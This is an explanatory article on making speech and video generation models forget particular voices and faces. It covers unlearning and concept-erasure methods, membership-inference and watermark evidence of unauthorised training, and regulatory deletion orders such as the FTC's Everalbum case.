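With 100 blocked speakers, the four versions of the method scored between 0.51 and 0.64, barely better than no separation. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices become too crowded, so pushing the output away from one blocked speaker pushes it towards another. Their filter, when given the speakers' true identities, still scored 0.91. Looking speakers up in a list scales much better than changing the model, if the system can recognise them.

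Lertpetchpun and colleagues also warn about leakage in which a model blocks one person's voice but produces a voice close to another blocked person's. After the changes, outputs still had an average similarity score of about 0.91 with the closest other blocked speaker. But the filter with perfect knowledge scored 0.91 with 15 speakers and 0.94 with 100, so the measure mostly reflects the high scores WavLM produces even for different readers.

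Using permitted people as targets has another drawback. Given a blocked sample, the model imitates the style of a real reader, who may not have agreed to have it copied either. Kim and colleagues' method produces an invented voice instead.

### Speech recognisers, where the usual aim makes sense

A speech recogniser cannot copy anyone's voice, so a sensible goal is a model that behaves as if it had never trained on a particular person's speech. This goal concerns consent to training more than consent to replication.

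Unlearning is meant to remove a privacy risk. Liu (2025), in *Unlearning LLM-Based Speech Recognition Models*, notes that recognisers built on language models may memorise examples from their training data. A recogniser fine-tuned on recordings of patients might also reveal that a particular person took part in a medical study. Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *Speech Unlearning*, studied keyword spotting and speaker identification and found speech considerably harder to unlearn than images or text.

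*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove five people's voices from a speech recogniser fine-tuned on recordings of 100 people. The researchers trained an extra component to find each person's voice in the sixth layer of the network, located the centre of that person's recordings there, and pushed the recordings away from it. Ordinary training on the other 95 people's recordings kept the transcription accurate.

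To check whether the unlearning had worked, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the recogniser's activations whether a speaker had been in the training data. It scored 60.1 for the five speakers before unlearning and 52.6 afterwards, almost the same as the 52.7 for a recogniser trained without them. The word error rate for the five rose only from 8.9 to 9.6 per cent.

Two of the comparison methods left the recogniser unable to transcribe the forgotten people, with word error rates above 99 per cent. If a hospital used either method after a patient withdrew consent, its dictation software could no longer transcribe her speech.

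Even the best method made it easier to tell that the 95 remaining speakers were in the training data. The classifier's score for them rose from 70.4 to 74.8, compared with 69.8 for the retrained recogniser. Ok and colleagues, however, count a high score here as a sign that the model preserved these speakers' identities.

### What a determined user could do

The tests above mostly use ordinary samples and settings, but someone trying to copy a forgotten voice can change both. For example, they can adjust the model's guidance strength, which controls how much it relies on the sample and text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, setting guidance strength to zero raised the forgotten speakers' similarity from 0.169 to 0.265. That is still within the normal range for different people, so this change did not restore the voices.

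Kim and colleagues retrained the altered model on the ten forgotten speakers. With about 15 minutes of audio from each, the similarity between the model's copies and the real voices rose to 0.735, above the 0.708 measured before the forgetting. This took a quarter as many training steps as the forgetting had. With one minute from each, similarity stayed at 0.162. In both cases the model became much worse at copying other people's voices, so Kim and colleagues argue that an attacker who does this has built a new model for those ten voices rather than recovered the original.

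That distinction matters little to a podcaster or audiobook reader, who usually has far more than 15 minutes of speech online. Retraining with one minute of speech failed, but that is weak reassurance for everyone else, because Kim and colleagues tried only one kind of retraining. The "professional clones" in *Alania-2* need as little as 80 seconds of speech, and an attacker could try the same technique on a model that has been made to forget someone.

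None of these studies tested altered samples, such as a clip with a slightly raised pitch. The teacher-guided model distinguishes forgotten speakers from people who sound somewhat like them. This is good for the similar-sounding people, but it might also let a slightly altered sample of a forgotten speaker get past the block. Kim, Kang and colleagues say that they did not study deliberate attacks, and they leave models other than Voicebox to later work.

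Lertpetchpun and colleagues point out that TruS, like a filter, offers no protection once a model is public. Changing the parameters is stronger, but a developer cannot take back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and releasing a newer version that has forgotten someone does not change those copies. A user can also switch to another model that has never been made to forget that person.

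## Can a video model be made to forget a face?

Developers can make a video model largely stop producing a famous person's face when a user types their name. In the best published results, the rate at which software recognised the erased person fell from 60–89 per cent to below 10 per cent, and the model mostly kept its ability to produce other celebrities' faces. This could help people who never agreed to be in the training data, because the alternative is to retrain the model without them. But the video tests cover only celebrities and typed names, and users can also copy a face from an uploaded picture.

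### How a name turns into a face

Suppose a user asks for "Taylor Swift walking along a beach". A separate network, the text encoder, splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers. The video model turns noise into video in steps. At each step, its attention layers link these numbers to regions of the picture, so that "Swift" affects the region that is becoming a face. The model's activations then contain a pattern that represents her face.

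Most models also use a technique called guidance to exaggerate the effect of the prompt. At each step, the model makes one prediction without the prompt and one with it, then moves further in the direction of the difference. If the predictions are 2 and 3 and the guidance strength is 5, the program uses 2 + 5 × (3 − 2) = 7.

A developer can break the link between a name and a face in the text, in the attention layers or in the activations. Researchers call these methods concept erasure because they can also remove objects, painting styles and nudity.

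### Changing the prompt: VideoEraser

The method in *VideoEraser* leaves the model's parameters alone and works while the video is being generated:

1. The program deletes each token in turn and measures how far the rest of the prompt lies from the celebrity's name. If the distance grows by more than a set proportion, the token is a trigger. "Swift" would be one, and "beach" would not.
2. It removes the part of each trigger's numbers that points towards the name, then adjusts the result to fit the rest of the prompt.
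3. At each step, the model makes an extra prediction from the celebrity's name alone, and guidance pushes the video away from it.

If *u* is the prediction without text, *p* the prediction from the adjusted prompt and *c* the prediction from the name, the program uses

*u* + *w*·[(*p* − *u*) − *μ*·(*c* − *u*)]

With *u* = 0, *p* = 5, *c* = 4, *w* = 1 and *μ* = 0.5, the result is 5 − 2 = 3, compared with 5 under ordinary guidance. The value of *μ* starts low so that the scene's layout can form first, and it is the same for every frame to keep the video smooth. Generation takes about 1.4 times as long unless the computer makes the predictions in parallel.

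### Training the model to avoid a name: T2VUnlearning

In *T2VUnlearning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model instead. They found that a model trained to forget "beagle dog" still produced one when prompted with "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". They therefore have a language model write detailed prompts about the target, and the original video model partly generates videos from them. The method needs no footage of the person to be forgotten, whereas the speech methods need recordings.

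The original model then makes a prediction without text, *u*, and one with the prompt, *c*. The training target is

*u* − *η*·(*c* − *u*)

where *η* sets the strength of the erasure. If *u* is 2, *c* is 5 and *η* is 1, the target is −1. The name used to move the prediction up by 3, and the model learns to move it down by 3.

Training changes only adapters, small modules added after each attention layer. One penalty discourages the adapters from altering parts of the picture that the model does not associate with the target. Another makes the model keep its old predictions for something similar, such as a different person's face. Ye and colleagues added this second penalty because forgetting a single concept had damaged many others in HunyuanVideo, an open-weight video model.

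### Finding the features of one face: EraseSAE

Wang and colleagues try to isolate the activations that represent one person. Their method, EraseSAE, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They reserve one group of features for scenery and a separate group for each celebrity. A training penalty discourages a celebrity's features from responding to the background or to anyone else.

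The program then scores each feature. If *a* is its average activation on the target's face and *b* is its highest average on the background or on any other celebrity, the score is roughly

*a* · max(0, log(*a*/*b*))

A feature with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11. If it responded as strongly to another celebrity as to the target, *b* would also be 0.8 and the score would be zero. The program keeps the highest-scoring features that respond to the target consistently.

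During generation, these features show where the person appears in each frame, and the program steers only that area towards a neutral prompt. This added almost nothing to the time per frame on CogVideoX-5B, another open-weight model, but nearly doubled it on HunyuanVideo, from 3.55 to 6.97 seconds.

### What happened in the celebrity tests

The VideoEraser and EraseSAE studies both used a detector from GIPHY, a company that hosts animated images, to predict which celebrity a picture shows. Each study erased five famous people, one at a time, and checked whether the model could still produce the others. EraseSAE's five were Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift, with 200 test prompts for each.

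| Method and video model | Erased person recognised, before | Erased person recognised, after | Others recognised, before | Others recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEraser on AnimateDiff | 59.6% | 5.0% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| VideoEraser on CogVideoX-5B | 63.4% | 25.0% | 63.4% | 52.1% |
| EraseSAE on CogVideoX-5B | 63.4% | 8.0% | 63.4% | 58.6% |
| EraseSAE on HunyuanVideo | 67.1% | 19.2% | 67.1% | 61.5% |

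The first row comes from VideoEraser's developers and the rest from Wang and colleagues. The unmodified models produced a recognisable celebrity only about two times in three, so the results after erasure should be compared with the "before" columns.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, VideoEraser almost completely removed Trump, whom the detector still recognised only 3.00 per cent of the time. The detector recognised the other four people 19 to 42 per cent of the time. VideoEraser scored 52.10 for preserving identities that were not being erased, about 11 points below the unmodified model, while EraseSAE lost about 5 points. Wang and colleagues attribute VideoEraser's loss to damage to features that many faces share.

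Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, explain this kind of damage for still-image models. The direction that represents a celebrity inside an attention layer also contains what all faces have in common, so removing the whole direction harms other people. Their remedy is to record the directions of some people the model should keep, and to erase along

*d* = (*C* + *γI*)⁻¹·*t*

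Here *t* is the celebrity's direction, *C* measures how strongly the kept people use each direction, *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* is a constant. Suppose *t* is (3, 1), where the first number stands for general face structure and the second for a distinctive feature. If the kept people use only the first, with a strength of 4, and *γ* is 0.5, then *d* is (3/4.5, 1/0.5), or about (0.67, 2), so the erasure acts mainly on the celebrity's distinctive feature.

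EraseSAE's good preservation score may be partly due to how it was tested. Each time, it had to preserve the faces of four celebrities whose features its autoencoder had already learned to distinguish. The test would be fairer if it included a sixth person whom the autoencoder had not learned to distinguish.

### Does it matter which layer the method changes?

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) found in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* that the same edit has very different effects at different depths of the text encoder. Their clearest figures are for nudity. An edit at layer 14 cut the share of frames showing nudity from 67.3 to 1.5 per cent, but the videos hardly matched their prompts, with the score for this falling from 23.12 to 7.38. At layer 20, nudity remained in 13.4 per cent of frames and the score was 16.45.

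CLEAR compares prompts that include the target with similar prompts that leave it out, and searches for the layer where the two are easiest to separate. It then subtracts the target's features at that layer. Editing the best two layers together worked worse than editing one.

Xie and colleagues used the face recogniser FaceNet to measure how closely the generated person resembled the real one. On the video model Wan2.2-5B, average similarity for five politicians and royals fell from 0.496 to 0.015 with CLEAR and to 0.022 with T2VUnlearning. On the smaller CogVideoX-2B, VideoEraser reduced it the most, from 0.464 to 0.114, while CLEAR reached 0.180 and T2VUnlearning 0.208. The scores cover only the erased people, so they do not show how erasure affected other people's faces.

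Results for the same method also vary widely between studies. When Xie and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Wan2.2-5B, T2VUnlearning cut the average rate at which the objects appeared from 61.8 to 24.5 per cent. When a rival group later erased all the objects at once from a smaller Wan model, the same method cut the rate only from 77.8 to 65.7 per cent. The studies used different models and numbers of targets, and uneven tuning may also have played a part, as it may have with the speech models.

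### Thirty people at once

A company that honoured removal requests would have to erase many people from one model. In *FADE*, the rival group of Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) erased 30 celebrities at once from Wan2.1-1.3B. The detector's recognition rate for them fell from 88.6 to 6.4 per cent, while the rate for ten celebrities the model was meant to keep fell only from 90.8 to 86.1 per cent. With VideoEraser, the rates were 19.8 per cent for the erased people and 74.5 per cent for the others.

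FADE first uses a single calculation, which takes about a minute, to make the attention layers redirect every erased name to a neutral alternative. It then trains a small adapter for each person, using prompts about the other erased people as examples the adapter should not affect. A router compares the words of each prompt with the erased names and switches on only the adapters it needs. Each adapter takes about four hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 30 one at a time would take about 120 hours, but a company could train them in parallel.

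The method has not been tested on requests to forget more people after the model's release, which is when requests would normally arrive. In speech models, forgetting a second speaker undid the forgetting of the first.

FADE also deals with a problem specific to video, in which an erased face can reappear for a few frames. If a person is recognisable in 4 frames out of 80, the average across frames is only 5 per cent, but anyone can take a screenshot of those 4. Li, Deng and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the worst frame and the average. In their object tests, a version of FADE that treated every frame alike had a slightly lower average than the full method (4.2 against 4.9 per cent) but a larger gap (8.5 points against 2.7).

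### People who are not famous

Everyone in these tests is a public figure, and the models could not reproduce even all of their faces well. Before erasure, Wan2.2-5B's videos of Angela Merkel scored only 0.15 for similarity to her, compared with 0.66 for Obama, so a low score afterward is little evidence that the erasure worked. For most private people, the models probably have no link between name and face to erase. People in between, such as a regional newsreader with a few hundred captioned pictures online, are harder cases. GIPHY's detector can score only people it was trained to recognize, so a test on anyone else would have to compare the videos with a photograph.

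Common names are another problem. FADE's router looks for the closest match between any word in the prompt and any word in an erased name, and its developers acknowledge that the "English" in "English springer" may switch on the dog's adapter for a prompt about an English garden. If a man called John Smith asked to be forgotten, the router might switch on his adapter for any prompt containing "John", and the model could not tell him apart from other John Smiths.

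Removing one exact phrase, such as a person's name, can also miss paraphrases, because a concept occupies a region of the text encoder's output. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with image models. Its method trains on the target's name in varied contexts, such as "Henry Cavill waving", each paired with a neutral person in the same context, so that the model learns to change the person and keep the waving.

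### Pictures and voices

A user can also give the model a face by uploading a reference picture. VideoEraser detects trigger words, which a picture doesn't contain. EraseSAE might respond to a face however it entered the model, but Wang and colleagues tested it only with text prompts.

Researchers have begun to work on this with still images. *PIU* (2026) removes identities from Arc2Face, a model that generates portraits from a face embedding instead of a name, and treats that as a different problem from erasing a word. *IREU* (2026) covers portrait generators that start from a user's photo. It retrains only the encoder that reads the photo, using pairs of pictures that differ in identity, so that the output shows someone else. This is close to what speaker unlearning does with a voice sample, and it is the kind of forgetting most people would need. Neither study tests video.

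None of the video studies erased a voice, because the models they used produce silent clips. Newer systems such as Sora 2 also generate speech. If such a model had learned a celebrity's face and voice, removing only the face could leave the voice recognisable.

### After the model is released

EraseSAE runs alongside a video model whose parameters never change, though Wang and colleagues describe it as just as permanent as methods that retrain the model. VideoEraser and CLEAR also run alongside an unchanged model. FADE blends edited parameters with the originals during generation, so it has to keep both, and T2VUnlearning puts all its changes into added modules. As with the speech filters, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the additions.

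Even a change to the parameters may not last. People often fine-tune open image models to add a new character or style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) report in *Erased but Recoverable* that this can weaken or reverse an erasure, even when the new material is unrelated to the erased concept. They made erasure last longer by making the change outside the parts of the attention layers that fine-tuning normally preserves. Their experiments used still-image models, and the celebrity tests on video models involved no further training.

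People can also protect their own footage before they post it. *KVeil* (2026), which won a competition on protecting videos from AI copying, alters a video so that models reproduce the person's identity less well, whether a user supplies the video as a reference or fine-tunes a model on it. The method does not depend on the developer's cooperation, but it cannot protect footage that is already online or clips that other people post.

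## How can unauthorised training be proved, and what can be ordered?

A narrator who suspects that a company trained a speech model on her audiobooks usually cannot see the training data. She can test the model from outside, look for a mark she hid in her recordings or for outputs that repeat them, or obtain the company's records through a lawsuit. The records are the best evidence, but she normally needs some other evidence before a judge will order the company to hand them over.

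### Testing a model for a familiar voice

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on particular data. It works because models tend to reproduce their training examples slightly more accurately than other material. In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried it on three speech models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, after fine-tuning them on recordings of British and other English speakers.

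To test for a person, the tester needs access to the model and a few clips of that person's speech, which need not be the clips the developer used:

1. The tester gives the model a clip and its transcript, and has it speak the same words.
2. The tester repeats this five times for each clip, because the output varies.
3. A program joins the generated clips together, does the same with the originals, and computes a speaker embedding for each.
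4. If the similarity is above a threshold, the test reports that the model trained on that person.

Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of speakers whose voices had not been used in training. In one series of tests, it identified about 47 per cent of the speakers whose voices had been used from one clip, 82 per cent from three clips and 95 per cent from seven to nine. It worked less well on XTTS-v2, probably because fine-tuning does not change the part of that model that produces the sound.

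These results come from models fine-tuned on a few thousand recordings, which leaves a strong trace of each speaker. A podcaster who was one of a million speakers in a general model's training data would probably leave a much weaker trace. When Kim and colleagues retrained Voicebox without ten readers' recordings, its imitations of their voices hardly changed.

The 1 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks. Each experiment used 50 speakers, some for fine-tuning and the rest as the unused group, so the unused group was too small to measure a 1 per cent rate from one sample per speaker. The figure must come from repeated samples of the same few voices, and it may not hold for a voice unlike any of them.

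A negative result doesn't clear the developer either. Cai and colleagues also tried differentially private training, which limits and blurs the influence of each example. The test then detected fewer than 2 per cent of the speakers whose voices had been used, though this kind of training usually makes the speech worse.

An expert with access to a model's internal activations can look for signs that a person's data was used in training, but needs a second model, trained without that data, for comparison. In one layer of the speech recogniser that Ok and colleagues studied, a classifier was correct about 75 per cent of the time for five people in the training data, and 52 per cent of the time for a recogniser trained without them. The gap in their summary table is much smaller. In the earliest layers the classifier scored above 80 per cent for both recognisers, so an expert who had tested only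 the one trained on those five people could have mistaken ordinary differences between voices for proof of training. Usually only the developer could train the comparison model.

### What a 1 per cent error rate does to a million people

Suppose a regulator runs the test on a million people, of whom 1,000 were in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test would wrongly flag 9,990 of the other 999,000.

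| Clips per person | Used people flagged | Unused people flagged | Share of flagged people who were in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 470 | 9,990 | 4.5% |
| Three | 820 | 9,990 | 7.6% |
| Seven to nine | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Perfect detection | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |

If 1 in 1,000 of the people tested were in the training data, a test that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would be wrong about ten of every eleven people it flagged. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,000 before half of the flagged people had been in the data.

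A single narrator with good reason for suspicion is in a much better position. With seven to nine clips, the test flags 95 per cent of speakers whose recordings were used in training and 1 per cent of those whose recordings were not, so a positive result multiplies the odds that hers were used by 95. If the odds were even beforehand, perhaps because the developer's training summary lists the site that hosts her readings, they become 95 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent.

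In most American civil cases, a claimant has to show that her account is more likely true than not. A positive test result would meet that standard if the other evidence gave at least a 1 in 96 chance that she was in the training data. A law firm that tested 500 clients and sued on behalf of everyone who tested positive would have the same problem as the regulator, because about five clients who were not in the data would test positive by chance.

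I would not expect the test to persuade a court on its own yet.

When US federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence, they ask whether anyone has tested the method, how often it is wrong and whether other experts accept it. A method from September 2026, with error rates measured on small fine-tuned models, would face serious objections at trial. It could be more useful earlier, when a judge decides whether a case may proceed, because it would provide the kind of facts that Google and Meta said the voice actors suing them had not offered. An expert could strengthen the evidence by running the same test on several hundred similar narrators who have never published a recording, and showing where the claimant's result ranks among theirs.

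### Marking recordings before release

A speaker can also prepare evidence in advance by hiding a "radioactive" mark in her recordings, meaning one that models pick up in training. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) reports that a music model trained on marked audio produced the mark more often and more strongly than a model trained on clean audio. The difference was hard to detect, though, and an ordinary claimant has no clean version of the developer's model for comparison.

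Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, put the mark in a more robust place. Most watermarks are faint sounds added to the audio, which training can easily smooth away. LambdaMark converts a recording into a table of numbers describing its content, with one column for each short stretch of time, and adds the same small shift to every column:

*δ* = *α*·‖*z*‖·*f*

Here *f* is a direction that encodes the owner's message, ‖*z*‖ is the average size of the columns, and *α* sets the strength. For example, if *f* is (0.6, 0.8), the average size is 10 and *α* is 0.1, the program adds (0.6, 0.8) to every column. It then turns the table back into sound. The detector averages the columns of a suspect recording and reads the message from the result. Because every marked recording has the same shift, a model fine-tuned on them can learn it as a feature of the voice.

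The detector was about 99.92 per cent accurate on audiobook clips after common distortions such as noise. That figure is for detecting the mark in recordings, not in speech from a model trained on marked recordings. If half the test clips were unmarked, that accuracy could still mean up to 1.6 false alarms per 1,000 unmarked clips. The mark remained detectable in the output of three audio models after fine-tuning, including the voice-cloning model YourTTS, and survived attempts to remove it.

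A mark would probably persuade a court more easily than membership inference, because the owner chose the message beforehand and an expert can estimate the chance of a coincidence. A random 16-bit message would match by luck about once in 65,000 attempts. An owner could also give each recipient a different message. If Ana's archive had done that, a model trained on dataset C might have shown which recipient's copy had leaked.

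Marking does not help with recordings already online, and the LambdaMark experiments, like those on membership inference, cover only fine-tuning. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) describes a related method that worked when marked recordings made up only 1 per cent of the training data, but the tests used models that classify sounds, not models that generate speech.

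### Outputs that repeat a recording

If a model reproduces a passage of someone's recording that was not in its input, that is very strong evidence that it was trained on the recording. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI partly because ChatGPT had reproduced well-known song lyrics in response to simple prompts.

Speech models make this kind of evidence hard to collect, because the user normally supplies both the words and the voice. To test whether a single recording had been used in training, Cai and colleagues gave the model the recording and its transcript, asked it to speak the same words, and compared the result with the original, moment by moment. At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the test identified only 28 per cent of the recordings used in training. It worked about as well when the unused recordings in the comparison came from speakers in the training data, so it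 detects the particular recording and not just the voice. Recordings with few pauses were the easiest to detect.

Playing a close imitation to a jury would prove little about training if the prompt contained the original recording, because the model could have cloned the voice from the prompt. Only a statistical comparison can distinguish training on a recording from this kind of cloning. The single-recording test also requires the tester to know which public model the developer started from.

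Cai and colleagues suggest their approach could extend to video editing systems, but they did not test this. For a well-known face, prompting the system with the person's name is a simpler test, since any likeness it produces has to come from training. This test cannot show which pictures the developer used or who owned them.

### Documents

Emails, download logs and lists of training files can directly show whether a company trained a model on someone's voice or face. In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, wrote to a founder of the dating site OkCupid that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the message appears in court documents.

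Getting such documents can take years. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began investigating OkCupid after a newspaper report in 2019. It had to go to court to make the company hand over information, and announced a settlement only in March 2026. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, had tried to obstruct the investigation.

Documents have no false alarm rate, but they can be incomplete. A developer that never recorded where its clips came from may have no such records to hand over. A judge can penalise a company for destroying evidence during a lawsuit, but usually not for keeping poor records before a lawsuit was likely.

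### Damages, injunctions and settlements

A claimant who proves unauthorised training can usually ask for money. Illinois sets minimum sums for each violation, but elsewhere she may have to show what the use was worth. A natural measure is the licence fee, which could be small because any one speaker contributes little to a general model. Paul Lehrman, for example, earned $1,200 for the recordings that Lovo used.

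She can also ask for an injunction, an order to stop doing something. A judge is more likely to order a company to withdraw a clone of her voice than a general model that thousands of customers use. Under US copyright law, a judge can order infringing copies destroyed, which Presley's estate has requested in its case against Suno. Whether a trained model counts as a copy of the recordings is unsettled.

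Settlements often leave the model alone. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books required it to destroy the files it had downloaded, but not any models.

### The Everalbum order

The FTC made Everalbum delete people's pictures and the models built from them. This is the clearest example of such an order involving faces, though Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the idea to the earlier Cambridge Analytica case.

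Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, in February 2017 the company added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. Everalbum turned face recognition on for all users and gave them no way to turn it off. From May 2018 it asked users in Texas, Illinois, Washington and the EU for permission, and from April 2019 it asked everyone else. Of about 300,000 people who answered, a quarter said no.

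Between September 2017 and August 2019, Everalbum trained its own face recognition four times, combining millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets. It discarded the first two versions and sent the third to a government laboratory for accuracy testing. It used the fourth in the app and in Paravision, a product it sold to businesses for security and access control.

For the fourth dataset, Everalbum used only images from people who had turned face recognition on or agreed to it. But in its message, the company had asked whether Ever could "automatically create albums of you and your friends", without mentioning training a product for other companies.

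The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving users in two ways. The company had implied that face recognition was off unless users turned it on. It had also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept those of about 36,000 people who had done so. The FTC did not separately charge Everalbum with training without consent. This limits the case as a precedent, because a developer that collects strangers' podcasts from the web may never have promised them anything.

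The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company three deadlines:

- within 30 days, delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts;
- within 90 days, delete the face embeddings of everyone who had not expressly agreed to them;
- within 90 days, delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

The last item covered models trained on data from people who had agreed as well as those who had not. Its wording would also rule out unlearning as a way to comply, because a model altered to remove the influence of some users' data was still partly built from that data. Everalbum also had to get express consent, separately from its privacy policy, before using customers' biometric information to train face recognition again.

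The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC (2021) announced the final order on 7 May 2021, after a 4–0 vote. It could not fine the company because the law does not allow fines for a first offence of this kind.

### Later orders

| Case | What the company had to do | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Delete photos, face embeddings and models | None |
| Amazon's Alexa, 2023 | Delete certain voice recordings and stop using them for training | $25 million |
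| Amazon's Ring cameras, 2023 | Delete videos and the models derived from them | $5.8 million |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Delete face images and the models built from them; stop using face recognition in its shops for five years | None |
| OkCupid and Match, 2026 | Stop misrepresenting how they use data | None |

The Alexa order is the one most relevant to speech models. EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* quotes the order's ban on the "creation or improvement of any data product" using voice recordings that customers had asked Amazon to delete. The ban applied to future use, so Amazon did not have to delete models it had already trained. The FTC later advised companies that they must also delete data from back-ups and separate databases.

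The FTC may now be moving away from ordering deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that, on the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options remained available. The settlement did not require any deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, nevertheless certified in April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, 12 years after receiving the photos.

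In Europe too, regulators can order a developer to erase an unlawfully built dataset, or even the model itself, according to the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion on AI models. The best-known orders so far concern databases. France's regulator fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete French residents' data, then added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

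### What deletion costs, and who checks

The cost of retraining depends mostly on the size of the model. At the speed Kim, Kang and colleagues measured in their Voicebox experiments, repeating the model's original training would take about 1,450 hours on two processors and cost roughly $8,700 at $3 an hour per processor. Fish Audio's ten million hours of raw audio are about 200 times what Voicebox was trained on in those experiments, so retraining would cost about $1.7 million if the cost grew in proportion. A company would also lose sales while it rebuilt the model, and would lose any customers' clones that worked only with the old one.

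Everalbum seems to have stayed in business despite the loss. It closed the Ever app in September 2020, before the order, and renamed itself Paravision. Paravision stated in its compliance report that the technology it sells was trained only on public datasets, images of employees who had agreed in writing, and images from foreign suppliers that had promised to obtain consent.

The evidence that Paravision deleted the old models is its own sworn statement. A false statement would be perjury. The FTC could demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer, but the order did not require an outside audit. The FTC published the compliance report because the World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, had asked it to.

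Membership inference could provide an independent check for speech models. If it indicated that a replacement model had still been trained on the deleted speakers' voices, the regulator would have grounds to inspect the company's files, but the result would not prove that the company had lied.

### Where remedies run out

A company without money can't pay damages, as Lovo's bankruptcy may show. The FTC sometimes suspends penalties for this reason. MyChesCo's *FTC Announces Wide-Ranging Enforcement Actions on Privacy, Consumer Protection, and Anticompetitive Practices* reports that the FTC suspended a $500,000 penalty against the toy maker Apitor because of the company's finances. Deletion orders still work against a company that can't pay. The order against Everalbum also bound any successor and required notice of a bankruptcy within 14 days. Without such an order, a bankruptcy trustee could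 sell the models.

Deleting a model does not remove copies that other people have. An injunction binds the company, its staff and those who knowingly act with it, but not a stranger who has already downloaded an open-weight model. The developer can remove the official download, and a court might order a hosting site to do the same, but neither step removes copies on private computers. Even when a closed model is deleted, models built from it can remain, and The Next Web notes that nobody outside Clarifai knows whether anything derived from its deleted models survives.

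A developer abroad may ignore the order. The American company Clearview has disputed that European regulators have authority over it, so a fine is hard to collect unless the company has property or business in Europe. Regulators can more easily act against local distributors. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Its chatbot disappeared from the Italian app stores that week, but anyone in Italy could still download the model and run it on their own computer.
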